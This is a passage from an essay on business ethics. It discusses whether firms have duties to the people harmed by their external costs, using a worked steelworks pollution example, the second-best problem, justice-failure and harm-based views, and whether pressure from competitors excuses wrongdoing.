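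Some critics agree that markets have a purpose but define it more broadly. Sandberg and Walsh (2026) argue in *Between Ethics and Economics* that people in markets have some "moral leeway", or less demanding duties than friends and neighbours have, because markets tend to create a more prosperous and flourishing society. They consider Heath's approach an improvement on Friedman's and often reach practical conclusions similar to Heath's. But they think his exclusive focus on efficiency prevents firms from helping with social problems that market failures did not cause, including some forms of poverty.

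This dispute affects the smoke example less than one might expect. If markets exist to make society flourish, a firm that leaves its neighbours to bear 1,600 of damage still needs a defence. The numbered argument can therefore still work if another purpose replaces efficiency, though it might yield more duties, and the right amount of smoke might no longer be exactly the amount that comes from 60 units.

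### Firms that never agreed

A steelmaker might object that he went into business to make money, and that benefiting from an institution does not show that he has accepted its purpose. Von Kriegstein answers with the general principle that if an institution is just, or at least justifiable, people within it ought to act in ways that are compatible with its justification. This duty does not depend on their consent, but the institution must have a good justification.

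The steelmaker could instead justify competing by saying that the steel is his, that he may sell it at any price he likes, and that his rivals never had a right to their customers. Undercutting them would then need no special permission, so the argument would fail at its first steps. This is probably his best reply, but it does not help him much with the smoke. If he appeals to his property rights, the neighbours can appeal to theirs, and he will have to explain what entitles him to dirty their walls. The reply works better against McMahon's rule about the painting at the jumble sale, since a dealer who keeps quiet about its value takes only what the stallholder has agreed to sell.

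In *Ethics for Capitalists*, Heath argues that people can reasonably accept an economy that puts efficiency ahead of equality, because competition gives them a larger total to share. He relies on this kind of acceptance rather than on each firm's consent. In a review of the book, Pouryousefi (2023) objects that Heath says "we accept" these terms without giving much evidence that people do, or paying much attention to whose opinions count. Heath anticipated something like this objection, and is prepared to defend his theory as a form of rule-consequentialism, which judges rules by the results of people generally following them, if the appeal to acceptance fails.

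Pouryousefi thinks this retreat would create a problem for Heath, who himself says that consequentialist theories give a poor account of the moral discomfort people feel about markets. It would also bring Heath closer to Cohen and Peterson, who had said all along that his case rested on good results. The duty not to exploit market failures would no longer need anybody's agreement, but it would be only as strong as the evidence that firms produce better results by following it.

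## Can a firm in a real market tell what the duty requires?

Heath derived his rules from the conditions of perfect competition, which no real market meets. In *The General Theory of Second Best*, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster (1956) proved that a steelmaker in a real market cannot assume that each rule he follows will bring the economy closer to efficiency.

### When correcting one failure makes things worse

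Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something permanently prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions of efficiency, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". Correcting one market failure may therefore make the overall result worse when another cannot be removed. Economists call this the second-best problem.

This can happen because two failures sometimes partly offset each other. Moriarty (2019), in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, gives the example of a government that subsidises gas, oil and coal, so that people use too much of them and too little solar power. A subsidy for solar power would be another departure from perfect competition, but it could do more good than ending the coal subsidy, which might only lead people to switch to oil.

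"More good" here must mean a larger net gain, because the solar subsidy would hurt the oil companies. Moriarty thinks that McMahon and Heath are really talking about total welfare when they discuss imperfect markets, and that they should say so.

The effect can be large. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, describes an economy with three goods that people value equally. The first carries a tax that nobody can change, the third carries none, and the government is considering abolishing its tax on the second. That would satisfy one more condition of efficiency but also draw buyers away from the first good, which they already buy too little of. If the tax on the first good is 10 per cent, abolishing any tax of up to 9.6 per cent on the second lowers welfare. If the tax on the first is 100 per cent, abolishing any tax of up to 61 per cent on the second does so.

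### A polluting monopolist

Suppose that one company owns all the steelworks in the earlier example and nobody else can enter the market. Demand is still P = 100 − Q, and each unit still costs 20 to make and does 20 of damage to the neighbours. The company sells 40 units at 60 each. To sell a 41st, it would have to cut the price of every unit to 59. It would take in 59 for the extra unit but lose 1 on each of the other 40, so its revenue would rise by only 19, which is less than the 20 the unit costs to make.

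At 40 units, buyers gain 800, the owners gain 1,600 and the neighbours lose 800, so total welfare is 1,600. Suppose the company bears its external cost by compensating the neighbours. Each unit then costs it 40, so it cuts output to 30 and raises the price to 70. Buyers now gain 450, the owners gain 900 and the neighbours lose nothing, so total welfare falls by 250 to 1,350. It falls because the ten units the company stopped making were worth an average of 65 each to buyers and cost only 40 each, including the damage.

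The efficient output is 60 units, as it was under competition. The monopolist was already making less steel than that, and so less smoke than is efficient, before it took any account of the harm to its neighbours.

The result is different when the external cost is larger. If each unit does 60 of damage, its full cost is 80 and only the first 20 units are worth making. A monopolist that ignores the damage still makes 40, and total welfare is zero. If it bears the cost of the damage, it makes 10 units and welfare rises to 150.

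The point at which bearing the cost starts to help is easy to find. In this model, the welfare lost depends only on how far output is from the efficient amount. If the external cost is *e*, the efficient output is 80 − *e*. A monopolist that ignores the cost makes 40 units, and one that bears it makes half the efficient amount. When *e* is below 40, the monopolist is already making too little, so bearing the cost only makes matters worse. When *e* is higher, bearing the cost helps if 40 units is further above the efficient amount than half the efficient amount is below it:

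*e* − 40 > (80 − *e*)/2, which means *e* > 160/3, or about 53.

More generally, the external cost has to exceed two thirds of the gap between the most any buyer would pay (here 100) and the cost of production.

| External cost per unit | Efficient output and welfare | Monopolist ignores the cost | Monopolist bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 units, 1,800 | 40 units, 1,600 | 30 units, 1,350 |
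| 50 | 30 units, 450 | 40 units, 400 | 15 units, about 338 |
| 60 | 20 units, 200 | 40 units, 0 | 10 units, 150 |
| 100 | 0 units, 0 | 40 units, −1,600 | 0 units, 0 |

The economists Asch and Seneca found that the result depends on how large the external cost is relative to the monopolist's margin (its price minus its production cost). They noted that bearing part of the external cost may be better than bearing none. *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* extends their analysis with a formula for the right share to bear. In the row for an external cost of 50, for example, a monopolist that counted only 20 would make the efficient 30 units.

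Wrongly ignoring an external cost can do much more harm than wrongly bearing it. In this model, a monopolist that bears the cost when it should not reduces welfare by at most about 267. If it wrongly ignores a cost of 100 a unit, the loss is 1,600, and the loss grows without limit as the cost rises. The exact figures depend on the straight demand line, but the difference is more general. When a firm makes too little, society can lose at most the value of the product, while the damage from making too much can be many times that. So the second-best problem is a much better reason to doubt what the duty requires when the harm is small than when it is large.

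The loss of 250 in the first case also comes entirely from the higher price. The company could instead pay the neighbours 800 and go on selling 40 units at 60. Welfare would stay at 1,600, the neighbours would lose nothing, and the owners would gain 800, only 100 less than if they raised the price. Heath's 2023 list also includes a rule that firms use market power with restraint. A monopolist that fully obeyed both rules would charge 40, sell 60 units and pay the neighbours 20 for each, which is the efficient result. A monopolist can therefore hardly cite its own market power as a reason not to pay for the smoke. The theorem is a better defence for a firm when somebody else, such as a government that subsidises coal, is responsible for the other failure.

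### Rules of thumb

Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, concludes that Heath's approach provides no substantive ethical guidance. Moriarty also thinks the theory offers real firms little guidance in its present form. McMahon had already conceded much the same about his own rules.

Heath concedes a good deal to these critics. One of his rules is that firms should not seek tariffs, yet he writes that a country that already has even one tariff may be better off with more. But he thinks some form of every rule can survive if people look at particular exchanges instead of the economy as a whole. He argues that every voluntary exchange makes both sides better off, and that a firm that wastes resources is a poor custodian of them.

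Moriarty replies that this standard permits too much. If two sellers fix a high price, everyone who buys from them still gains, since otherwise they would not have bought. To explain what is wrong with price-fixing, Heath has to count the losses to society as a whole, and he then faces the second-best problem again.

Heath also describes the conditions of perfect competition as heuristics, or rules of thumb, for spotting gains that are likely to be illegitimate. A rule of thumb can be worth following even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Moriarty accepts that this might be true of Heath's rules, but says that Heath gives no evidence for it. He wants researchers to test the rules one at a time, because he suspects that some would fail. For example, if investment analysts had to tell their trading partners everything they had learned, they would have little reason to do research.

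A manager who knows too little to do better could perhaps fall back on the rules, as the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that governments should. Ng reasoned that if an official doesn't know which way to depart from the ideal rule, and mistakes do more harm the further he strays from the best policy, then a blind step in either direction does more harm than good on average. Lipsey objected that Ng had imagined an economy in which everything was ideal until one thing went wrong. Real officials start somewhere else, and the same reasoning would justify staying wherever they are, even for a steelmaker who had always released smoke.

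But few steelmakers are that ignorant. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, complains that critics read his theorem as advice to do nothing until somebody calculates the effects on the whole economy. He and Lancaster meant only that governments should not apply the ideal rules mechanically, one market at a time. In his view, if we know that a factory's smoke does net harm, we know it should be reduced, and taxing it makes sense even though nobody can work out all the tax's side effects.

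The monopolist is an awkward case for Lipsey's remark because it could reduce smoke only by making less steel, which was already too scarce. The problem mostly disappears if the company can reduce the smoke another way. Suppose a filter costs 4 a unit and removes all the damage. The monopolist's unit cost rises to 24, it sells 38 units at 62, and welfare rises from 1,600 to 2,166. Any such filter that costs less than about 14 a unit would raise welfare. One that costs between 15 and 20 would not, although a firm that had to pay for the damage would want to install it.

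The theorem also matters less when two failures are largely unrelated. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that Lipsey and Lancaster assume the variables are not separable, which roughly means the value of changing one depends on the others. For example, Hungarians would have been better off without lead paint in their paprika regardless of their government's policy on steel tariffs.

Some of Heath's rules therefore withstand the objection better than others. The rules against poisoning buyers and against leaving neighbours with damage that is cheap to prevent hold in nearly any market. The rule against seeking tariffs and any rule that would have a firm make less of something people need depend much more on what other governments and firms are doing. Moriarty thinks that a defender of the theory has to choose between doing whatever is efficient and following the rules even when doing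 so is inefficient. He finds the first option rather ordinary because it turns the theory into a form of consequentialism. That is not much of a drawback for a manager who has to decide about a filter.

### How much smoke is too much?

Even without a second-best problem, a firm may not know what efficiency requires. Endörfer and Larue imagine a firm that saves money by dumping toxic waste in a river, which affects the health of its customers downstream. Stopping completely might not be efficient, because it would raise the firm's prices, and the customers might prefer some pollution and lower prices. To find the efficient amount of pollution, the firm would have to know how much its customers would accept for a given saving.

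In an ordinary market, prices provide this kind of information. If a baker asks too much for bread, some of it goes unsold. But nobody trades in clean river water, so it has no price. Other market failures may distort the prices that do exist. The firm could offer its customers money to accept the pollution, but Endörfer and Larue expect the offer to be too high or too low. They conclude that Heath asks managers to act on prices that only a perfect market could reveal.

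Heath's best answer is that managers can usually tell when they are shifting costs instead of cutting them. In the river case, the manager would know that he is accountable for the pollution, but not how much treatment he should pay for. Heath's answer also helps less with products whose effects appear far away or years later.

Still, a firm in a competitive market needs to know less than Endörfer and Larue suggest. In the smoke example, the firms only have to know the damage per unit. If each firm counts that damage, 20 a unit, as part of its costs, the price rises to 40 and buyers choose to buy 60 units, so nobody has to work out that 60 is the right amount.

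Firms don't have to know the damage exactly either. Suppose they all mistakenly put it at 10 a unit. The price rises to 30, buyers take 70 units, and the total loss from overproduction falls from 200 to 50. An estimate of 30 also leaves a loss of 50, because the firms then make too little. Only an estimate above 40, twice the true figure, would be worse than ignoring the smoke. Firms might well be able to arrive at an estimate below 40 from the costs of washing, repainting and visits to the doctor.

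The calculation assumes that every firm does the same and that each unit causes the same damage. If the tenth chimney does more harm than the first, each firm also has to know how much the others are releasing. A monopolist would also have to know its own margin, because counting the damage could push its output further from the efficient amount.

A firm can also compare two options without knowing which option is best. Moriarty borrows an analogy from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out that nobody needs to know the height of the world's tallest mountain to tell which of two nearby mountains is taller. Sen was criticising theories of perfect justice, and Moriarty uses the point against rules that describe a perfect market. The point also applies to the manager with the river, who may never find the efficient amount of waste but can be fairly confident that a cheap treatment plant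 would be better than none.

Another defense of inaction is that the existing amount of pollution must be efficient, given what it costs to bargain. Endörfer and Larue describe somebody who finds a lost bicycle. He values it at $40 and its owner would pay $50 to have it back, but he doesn't know who the owner is, so no trade takes place. Economists could call this outcome efficient, given what the finder knows, but Endörfer and Larue find that sense of the word much less inspiring. Johnston and colleagues object when economists reason the same way about external costs, as if failure to reach an agreement showed that the harm should stay where it falls. This reasoning overlooks the real people who bear the costs. In the river case, the firm already knows roughly who is downstream, so it can do more than the finder of the bicycle.

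Endörfer and Larue would drop the search for efficiency. They propose that people in markets should avoid failures that they know, or should know, will impose severe and unjustifiable burdens on others. Steelworkers with good jobs might reasonably accept some air pollution that does not threaten their health, whether or not it is the efficient amount. This standard is much easier for a manager to apply, although he still has to judge which burdens are severe and what would justify them. It also gives him little guidance on smaller harms, such as dirty washing.

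### What one firm can do

The most direct step is abatement, or reducing the harm itself, such as with a filter or cleaner coal. It is often the best choice when it costs less than the damage it prevents. With abatement, the neighbours do not have to prove anything or accept the firm's estimate of what clean air is worth to them. But the firm has to make sure it does not just move the cost to somebody else, for instance by washing the soot from its smoke into the river.

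To choose between possible measures, a firm can use an internal price, which is a charge that it includes in its own calculations but that no outsider collects. Suppose the steelmaker tells its engineers to count the smoke from each unit of steel as a cost of 20. They will then install a filter that costs 4 a unit and reject one that costs 35. The charge changes what the firm does, but the neighbours receive no money from it. A manager could also set the charge so low that it never changes a decision, so having an internal price matters less than which decisions it affects.

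Compensation does the opposite. If the firm pays the neighbours 20 a unit, they lose nothing, but the smoke continues unless the payments give the firm a reason to reduce it. A payment for each unit would give it that reason, but a fixed yearly gift to the town would not, because the amount would be the same however much smoke the firm released. A single firm in a competitive market cannot add 20 to its price and expect to keep its customers, so it may have to choose cheaper measures or accept a lower return.

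Courts often cannot order such payments. CORE Econ's *Markets, efficiency, and public policy* explains that making people liable for harm is infeasible when somebody lacks the necessary information or a court cannot use it. Nobody can sue a smoker for the harm from second-hand smoke, for example. A firm that has measured its own emissions is in a better position than a court, because it can act on what it knows without waiting for the neighbours to prove it.

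Insurance suits accidents better than everyday smoke. Suppose a furnace has a one in a hundred chance each year of exploding and causing 50,000 in damage. An insurer would have to charge at least 500 a year on average to cover the claims, so the firm would pay for the risk before anything went wrong. An insurer that inspected the furnace could charge less for a safer one. Victims could also collect from the insurer if the explosion ruined the firm. But ordinary liability insurance covers only damages that the firm legally owes, and a fully insured firm may become careless if the insurer can't monitor it. For some harms, no insurer will offer enough cover.

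Finally, a firm can disclose what it releases and what it knows about the effects. Disclosure does not itself reduce the damage, but it helps with part of the knowledge problem. The steelmaker knows what comes out of the chimney and the townspeople know how it affects their washing and their lungs, so neither can estimate the damage well without the other's information. Disclosure also helps neighbours to bargain, buyers to choose and legislators to set a tax. Moriarty's worry about the investment analysts hardly applies here, since few firms measure their emissions in order to profit from knowing more than the people affected.

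### Who should be paid?

Forrester says a firm can comply by avoiding a harmful transaction or by compensating for it. Compensation has an advantage when the product is valuable. The 50th unit of steel is worth 50 to its buyer and costs 40, damage included, so refusing to make it would waste 10. If the firm makes it and pays the neighbours 20, they are no worse off and the buyer gets the steel. An absolute duty to avoid external costs would rule this out.

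*The Generalized Market Failures Approach* also treats identifying who is owed compensation as a separate problem, which is hard even in one smoky town. Suppose smoke from the steelworks lowers the rent of a house by 100 a year, and a tenant who moves in later suffers 100 a year of damage. The lower rent already compensates the tenant for the smoke. The loser is whoever owned the house when the steelworks opened, and he may have sold it at a low price and moved away. Paying the current residents is simple and may be the best the firm can do, but some of the money will go to people who have lost nothing.

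The river case raises a different difficulty, because the people downstream also buy the firm's goods at a low price, and the firm has to decide whether to subtract their savings from what it owes them. It should probably pay them the full amount, since competition gives the same low price to buyers who live far from the river and don't bear the pollution.

Different market failures also have different victims. A seller who hides a defect owes something to his own customers, and he can often find them through his records. A monopolist that charges 60 for steel also harms people who would have paid 50 and so bought nothing. No records show who they are, so the practical way to help them is to charge less. On this theory, a firm owes nothing to rivals who lose customers to its lower price.

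When the victims are scattered or unknown, a firm could spend the same amount on preventing similar harm elsewhere. A steelmaker whose smoke drifts over half a country might pay for cleaner furnaces in another town, which could bring total damage back to where it would have been without the steelmaker's smoke. This is a weaker remedy than compensation because the people who breathed the smoke would still receive nothing. Some harms cannot be remedied with money. No payment from a paprika seller could have made up for poisoning a child with lead, so his only acceptable choice was not to sell the paprika.

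## Do firms owe the same duties because of harm or injustice?

A paprika seller who poisons a child does wrong even if he knows nothing about market failures. The same may be true of a steelmaker whose smoke dirties the town. He may owe his neighbours something simply because he damages what is theirs, or because he profits from their weak position in an unjust society. Either way, the duty would not depend on an argument about what markets are for.

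### Harm without consent or compensation

Most people accept some version of the rule that nobody may damage other people or their property without their agreement, or at least without paying for it. The rule applies to a family that burns rubbish in the garden as much as to a steelworks. Endörfer and Larue use this reasoning to explain why external costs are wrong, since they leave people outside the deal worse off without their agreement or any compensation.

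In *Externalities as a Basis for Regulation* (2016), the philosopher Rutger Claassen links external costs to the harm principle. This principle, usually credited to John Stuart Mill, allows the state to restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Claassen criticises economists for measuring external costs in purely utilitarian terms, as losses of welfare to weigh against other people's gains.

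The smoke example shows why the measure matters. An economist finds a loss of 200 when the firms make 80 units and no loss when they make 60. But the smoke from 60 units still does 1,200 of damage, and the people who bear it can complain about all of it. The economist's total is also the same whether 1,200 households each lose 1 on their washing or one family loses 1,200 because its house becomes unfit to live in. Yet the economist does count the 50 a resident would pay never to see the chimney again, although few people would say an ugly chimney harms him.

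Taken literally, a rule against harm without consent would be far too strict, because in a town of 1,200 households a single refusal would close the works. Letting firms pay compensation instead of getting consent avoids this problem. But someone who takes a neighbour's bicycle and leaves its full price on the doorstep has still taken it without consent. Most people would probably accept payment for soot on a wall, even if nobody had asked them first, but they would be much less likely to accept it for a child's asthma.

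Competitors are a bigger difficulty for this view. A firm that undercuts a rival can do him far more damage than soot does to a wall, without his consent or any compensation. To explain why this is allowed, a defender of the harm rule must say either that the rival never had a right to his customers or, as Heath does, that the benefits of competition justify his loss. The harm rule therefore explains the duty to the neighbours more simply than Heath does, but it needs another premise to permit ordinary business.

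### Ann and Bob

The case of Ann, the apple grower who starves when red apples go out of fashion, tests that premise. Her competitor Bob, who grows blue apples, gains from her ruin. But neither can influence prices, and Bob has not broken any of Heath's rules.

Heath's answer is redistribution, based on the second welfare theorem. Under ideal conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by first redistributing what people own and then letting them trade at competitive prices. It could support Ann with a lump-sum tax, which takes a fixed amount from people whatever they do and so gives them no reason to work or trade less. Low prices would still encourage growers to switch to blue apples, but Ann would have enough to eat.

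Endörfer and Larue find this only partly satisfying, because redistribution also creates losers. Bob might even have to give up more for Ann's food than he gained from trading. They say Heath needs to show, rather than assume, that the gains from markets are large enough to prevent this.

That is a fair objection to Heath's claim that his theory is uncontroversial, but it doesn't show there is a better way to help Ann. Bob cannot raise the price of red apples, and if customers had a duty to go on buying them, Ann would keep growing fruit that nobody wanted. Redistribution is probably the right remedy. The more serious problem is that redistribution helps Ann only if the government actually carries it out.

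### When the state does not do its part

In Heath's theory, firms can concentrate on efficiency because the welfare state looks after equality. In *Justice Failure*, Singer (2016) compares this to boxing, where a boxer may fight as hard as he can because a referee and a ringside doctor are there to protect both men. Singer thinks a boxer ought to behave differently if one side has bribed the doctor or the organisers have moved the match to a jurisdiction with lax rules, and that firms are in a similar position when the state fails to secure justice.

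Singer calls it a justice failure when the state has not achieved some desirable form of equality that is compatible with efficiency. Heath accepts that real economies need more than free markets to be efficient. Singer applies the same second-best reasoning to justice, arguing that real societies may need more than taxes and benefits to be just.

Firms should therefore not create justice failures, not worsen or profit from them, and try to help remedy them. Singer distinguishes three kinds:

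- **Political:** some interests have far more influence over government than others. Firms should not take advantage of this.
- **Social:** people do not have equal rights and opportunities in practice. Firms should follow the spirit of anti-discrimination law, for example by training people whose schools failed them.
- **Distributive:** some people lack a decent share of wealth. Firms should not use tax loopholes or obstruct trade unions, and they should pay more than the market wage where that wage would be intolerable in a just society.

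Singer admits that it is not obvious why these duties should fall on firms. He thinks firms exist largely to overcome market failures, which gives them a special reason not to make those failures worse, but they do not exist to produce justice. He bases the duties instead on firms' power over hiring, investment and politics, and on their having taken over some of the state's functions, although he thinks other scholars exaggerate how far they have done so. Power is a good reason to expect a large company to help remedy an injustice. It is less relevant to the duty not to profit from one, which a corner shop can break by underpaying its only employee.

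On the justice argument, a deal can be wrong even if it satisfies the rules of every other view. Suppose the steelmaker can build in either of two towns. Residents of the rich town would accept 20 for the smoke from each unit of steel. Residents of the poor town, where the law once kept people out of good schools and jobs, would accept 8. Building in the poor town is efficient, and the neighbours have agreed to it and will receive what they asked for. Yet the firm saves 12 a unit because of an old injustice, so on Singer's view it seems to be profiting from a justice failure. It would be better to build in the poor town and pay its residents 20 a unit than to build in the rich town, which would not help them.

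Critics of this extension mostly object that it is inefficient. If a helper at the steelworks would work for 20 a day and adds 22 to the value of its output, hiring him makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A firm that thinks it must pay at least 25 will not hire him. The state could raise his income with less waste, for instance by taxing pollution and giving him part of the revenue. It can also make every firm comply, whereas many firms would ignore a purely moral duty. The objection is weaker where one employer dominates a town and keeps wages below the competitive level, because a higher wage could then make the labour market more efficient.

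Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, describes a compromise under which firms would take on duties of justice only where these do not conflict with Heath's rules. Following the spirit of anti-discrimination law would often pass this test, while paying a wage of 25 would often fail it. But the cost of the higher wage is decisive only if efficiency always comes first, and Heath does not claim this for society as a whole. The state could tax pollution or support the helper cheaply, but this does little for him if it will not do so.

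Another problem is who decides what justice requires. Singer starts from a modest list of commitments that he takes from John Rawls and thinks liberal societies share. He concedes that people disagree much more about how much material inequality is acceptable, and says that firms should generally not use their political power to promote their own view of it. But a company also acts on its own view when it decides what a decent wage is. Friedman's complaint about executives who govern without being elected applies more strongly to that decision than to a manager who covers the cost of his own firm's smoke.

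### Asking the public

Bennett thinks Heath's theory faces the same problem, even without Singer's additions. He gives the example of a company that can choose the price of its fizzy drinks. Some customers want to drink less but keep giving in to temptation, and a high price would help them. Others are happy with what they drink and would prefer a low price. Both prices may be efficient, so the company cannot use Heath's standard to decide whose interests to put first.

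In other cases a manager cannot tell which choice is more efficient. An oil cartel raises the price of oil, but that price would otherwise be too low because it leaves out damage to the climate, so the cartel offsets some of the damage. Heath has replied to worries of this kind that pollution and price-fixing are each almost always bad, but Bennett points out that the oil industry combines both.

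Bennett proposes that managers keep competing for profit within Heath's rules but seek democratic guidance where the rules leave them a choice. They should look first to the spirit of the law. If a government has decided to reduce obesity, the drinks company should go along with that goal, even if it could make an efficiency case for cheap drinks. But laws seldom deal with a single firm's decisions, so he expects most of the guidance to come from public debate.

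Bennett's main example is the price of a pneumonia vaccine that only Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline produced. An international partnership arranged low prices for the poorest countries. Jordan was too rich to qualify but too poor to vaccinate every child, and it had taken in about 2 million Syrian refugees. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières began a public campaign in 2015, and the companies eventually agreed to sell the vaccine to humanitarian organisations at the lowest global price. He admits that the companies seem to have given in to pressure rather than looked for guidance.

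His proposal partly answers Friedman, because managers would no longer rely only on their own values. They would still have to interpret a debate in which some views are better funded than others, and Bennett notes that companies themselves have paid for fake grassroots groups. Majority opinion is also a problem, because most of a town might prefer cheap steel and jobs to clean air while the street beside the steelworks gets most of the soot. Someone who bases the duty on harm can say that the street's residents have a claim the other voters cannot cancel. Bennett takes no position on whether managers should follow public demands that conflict with Heath's rules.

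### A ban on serious harm

Endörfer and Larue propose that people may make any exchange they expect to benefit both sides, as long as they neither exploit market failures that foreseeably cause serious harm nor discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, disability or age.

Both limits come from the contractualist idea that a market must be justifiable to each person in it, not just to people on average. People shut out of a market because of their race have no reason to accept it. They argue that workers also cannot rationally consent to a market that offers them only wages too low to live on, even if those wages are efficient.

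As worded, however, the ban on serious harm does not protect Ann. It covers only harm from market failures, and Endörfer and Larue insist that no market failure caused her ruin. Their remark about wages suggests that they want to protect people in her position, so they may need a wider rule or a duty on the state. They call the proposal schematic.

In *Market failures and moral failures*, Leffler (2024) presents a dilemma for theories of this family. If firms may not profit from any market failure, the theory condemns many legitimate profits. If it relies on a limited set of moral norms for markets, its defenders must explain why firms should follow only those norms. Leffler adds that everybody has a general reason to reduce the "moral horror of the world". A steelmaker may well have such a reason, but his neighbours' position differs from that of others who suffer, because he is causing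 their loss.

### Four answers for one steelworks

If a filter costs 4 a unit and prevents 20 of damage, these arguments all support installing it, because it is efficient, prevents harm, and doesn't burden people who already suffer injustice. The arguments give different answers when the remaining smoke is efficient or when the firm pays for it. In the table, the justice column covers only what Singer adds to Heath's rules.

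| What the firms do | Efficiency | Harm | Justice | Serious harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 80 units and pay nobody | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if they profit from the neighbours' unjust disadvantage | Wrong if the damage is serious |
| Make 60 units and pay nobody | No objection | Wrong, and they owe 1,200 | As above | As above |
| Make 60 units and pay in full, without asking | No objection | Acceptable for soot, doubtful for illness | Depends on whether injustice lowered the payment | Probably acceptable, unless money cannot make up for the harm |
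| Make 60 units and pay a poor town the low price it agreed to | No objection | No objection | Wrong if injustice explains the low price | No objection, unless the harm is serious and the town had no real choice |

The second row matters most in practice, because a firm that has cut its pollution to the efficient level will often say that it has done enough. The neighbours cannot rebut this by appealing to efficiency alone. They need a claim to clean air or clean walls, and Coase's argument left open whether they have one.

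Now suppose a government owns the steelworks, sets its output and allows no rivals. Its managers do not compete, so they need no special permission to take other firms' customers, and Heath's argument about the limits of that permission does not apply to them. Singer's argument about firms would also be unnecessary, since the managers work for the state and would share its duties of justice directly. Endörfer and Larue address their rules to people in markets, although the idea that conduct must be justifiable to everyone it affects would apply to a state manager too. The harm rule applies unchanged, because the soot does the same damage. Anyone who thinks the state's steelworks wrongs its neighbours in the same way as a private one therefore has good reason to treat harm as the basis of the duty to them. Heath's argument would still help explain why a private steelmaker may ruin a competitor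 but not dirty a stranger's walls.

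## Does pressure from competitors excuse a firm?

A steelmaker may answer that he cannot afford to keep his duty to the neighbours, whatever its basis, while his rival ignores it. Suppose two firms each choose between clean and dirty production. If only one uses dirty production, it undercuts its rival and takes most of the customers. If both do, neither wins customers from the other, and soot spoils some of the stock at both works. The table shows each firm's profit and the loss to outsiders, but leaves out any gain to buyers.

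| | Firm B clean | Firm B dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A clean | A 3, B 3, outsiders 0 | A 0, B 5, outsiders −4 |
| Firm A dirty | A 5, B 0, outsiders −4 | A 2, B 2, outsiders −8 |

If B stays clean, A earns 5 by polluting and 3 by staying clean. If B pollutes, A earns 2 by polluting and 0 by staying clean. So A pollutes whatever it expects B to do, and B does the same. Each earns 2, and outsiders lose 8.

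A rule that bound both firms would raise their profits to 3 each and prevent all the harm to the outsiders. A fine of 3 for polluting would be enough to enforce it, because each firm would then earn more by staying clean whatever the other did, and so neither would ever have to pay.

### Excuse or justification?

Heath thinks business ethicists have paid too little attention to pressure from competitors. Surgeons, for example, face no such pressure to copy a colleague who performs unnecessary operations. Heath concedes that competition would probably stop any company from following all his rules in the near term, but he holds that a rival's misconduct provides "at best an excuse" for joining in, "never a justification".

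He returned to the subject in a 2018 article, *"But Everyone Else Is Doing It"*. Silver and Garofalo report in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature* that one of his cases is the American pulp and paper industry around 2009. Regulatory loopholes rewarded mills for burning more fossil fuel, and companies did so to avoid bankruptcy, although the environmental harm was clear.

Ronald Green (1991), in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, argues that common practice can sometimes make an act right. He proposes five conditions to weigh together. Roughly, they concern:

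- whether refusing would unavoidably do the person serious harm;
- how much harm joining in would do to others;
- whether joining in would encourage more bad conduct;
- whether refusing would discourage it;
- whether refusing would lead to something even worse for other people.

If a firm can escape a lesser hardship only in ways that would put it out of business, Green counts going out of business as an unavoidable harm. Richard De George replied in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991) that people don't usually accept this sort of argument, and that children try it on their parents without success.

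Part of the disagreement between Heath and Green is verbal. Green calls an act justified if the person who does it deserves no blame, and Heath could agree that people deserve no blame for some acts he would only excuse. The rest depends on who is complaining. In the game, a firm that pollutes always gains 2, while its rival loses 3 and outsiders lose 4. If B already pollutes, it can hardly complain when A does the same. But the outsiders don't pollute, and they lose another 4 when A joins B. So A may be able to justify its conduct to B, but it needs an excuse for what it does to the outsiders.

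### When competitors break the law

Often a common rule already exists, but some firms break it. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes imagines widget makers who must all sell at the market price. Obeying a law, such as a tax, costs more than any firm's profit margin. One large firm stops obeying it and cuts its price by more than the others' margin, so they must either break the law too or sell at a loss.

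Hughes agrees that this is unfair to the honest firms. He argues that they must still obey laws that directly help to define who may use which physical or financial resources, such as laws on tax, overtime pay and air pollution, even if they go out of business as a result. Every business needs other people to respect its premises, stock and bank account, and its rights to these depend largely on law. It can't consistently demand that respect while taking what the law gives to somebody else. If a firm may evade tax because its competitors do, then an honest taxpayer may shoplift from the firm to make up for the disadvantage.

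A firm might propose a narrower principle, that it may break such laws only when it would otherwise fail, but this would also allow a customer whose own shop was failing to take the firm's stock without paying. Hughes blames the lawbreaking competitors for the unfairness, and the honest firm is not entitled to pass its losses on to the public.

He allows three main exceptions. Nobody has to give up his life to obey such a law, so domestic workers who earn barely enough to live on may work off the books if they have no alternative. A custom can also replace a law. In a 1977 case study that Hughes cites, Italian tax officials expected firms to underreport their profits by 30 to 70 per cent, and answered each return with a bill for several times the amount shown on it. Finally, some rules are useful but not essential to anybody's business. If one removal company ignores one-hour parking limits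 to save time, Hughes thinks its competitors are probably allowed to do the same.

The parking case is a counterexample to Heath's "never", because Hughes treats the later offenders as justified. Shoppers who can't find a space might disagree, but they lose little. Smoke from a steelworks is different, at least where the law limits it. Hughes's argument starts from legal rights, so it doesn't apply directly where no law limits the smoke.

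### The bank and the bubble

Allied Irish Banks (AIB) lent heavily to property developers before the crash of 2008. *Banking inquiry* in The Irish Times puts the bank's bailout at €21 billion and reports that one former managing director had issued €17 billion in land and development loans. Dermot Gleeson, the bank's former chairman, gave sworn evidence to an Irish parliamentary inquiry, the Houses of the Oireachtas' *Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis* (2015). In a passage that Silver and Garofalo quote, he said that "no bank could stop a bubble" and that if AIB had stopped lending, its competitors would have gleefully supplied its customers within a week.

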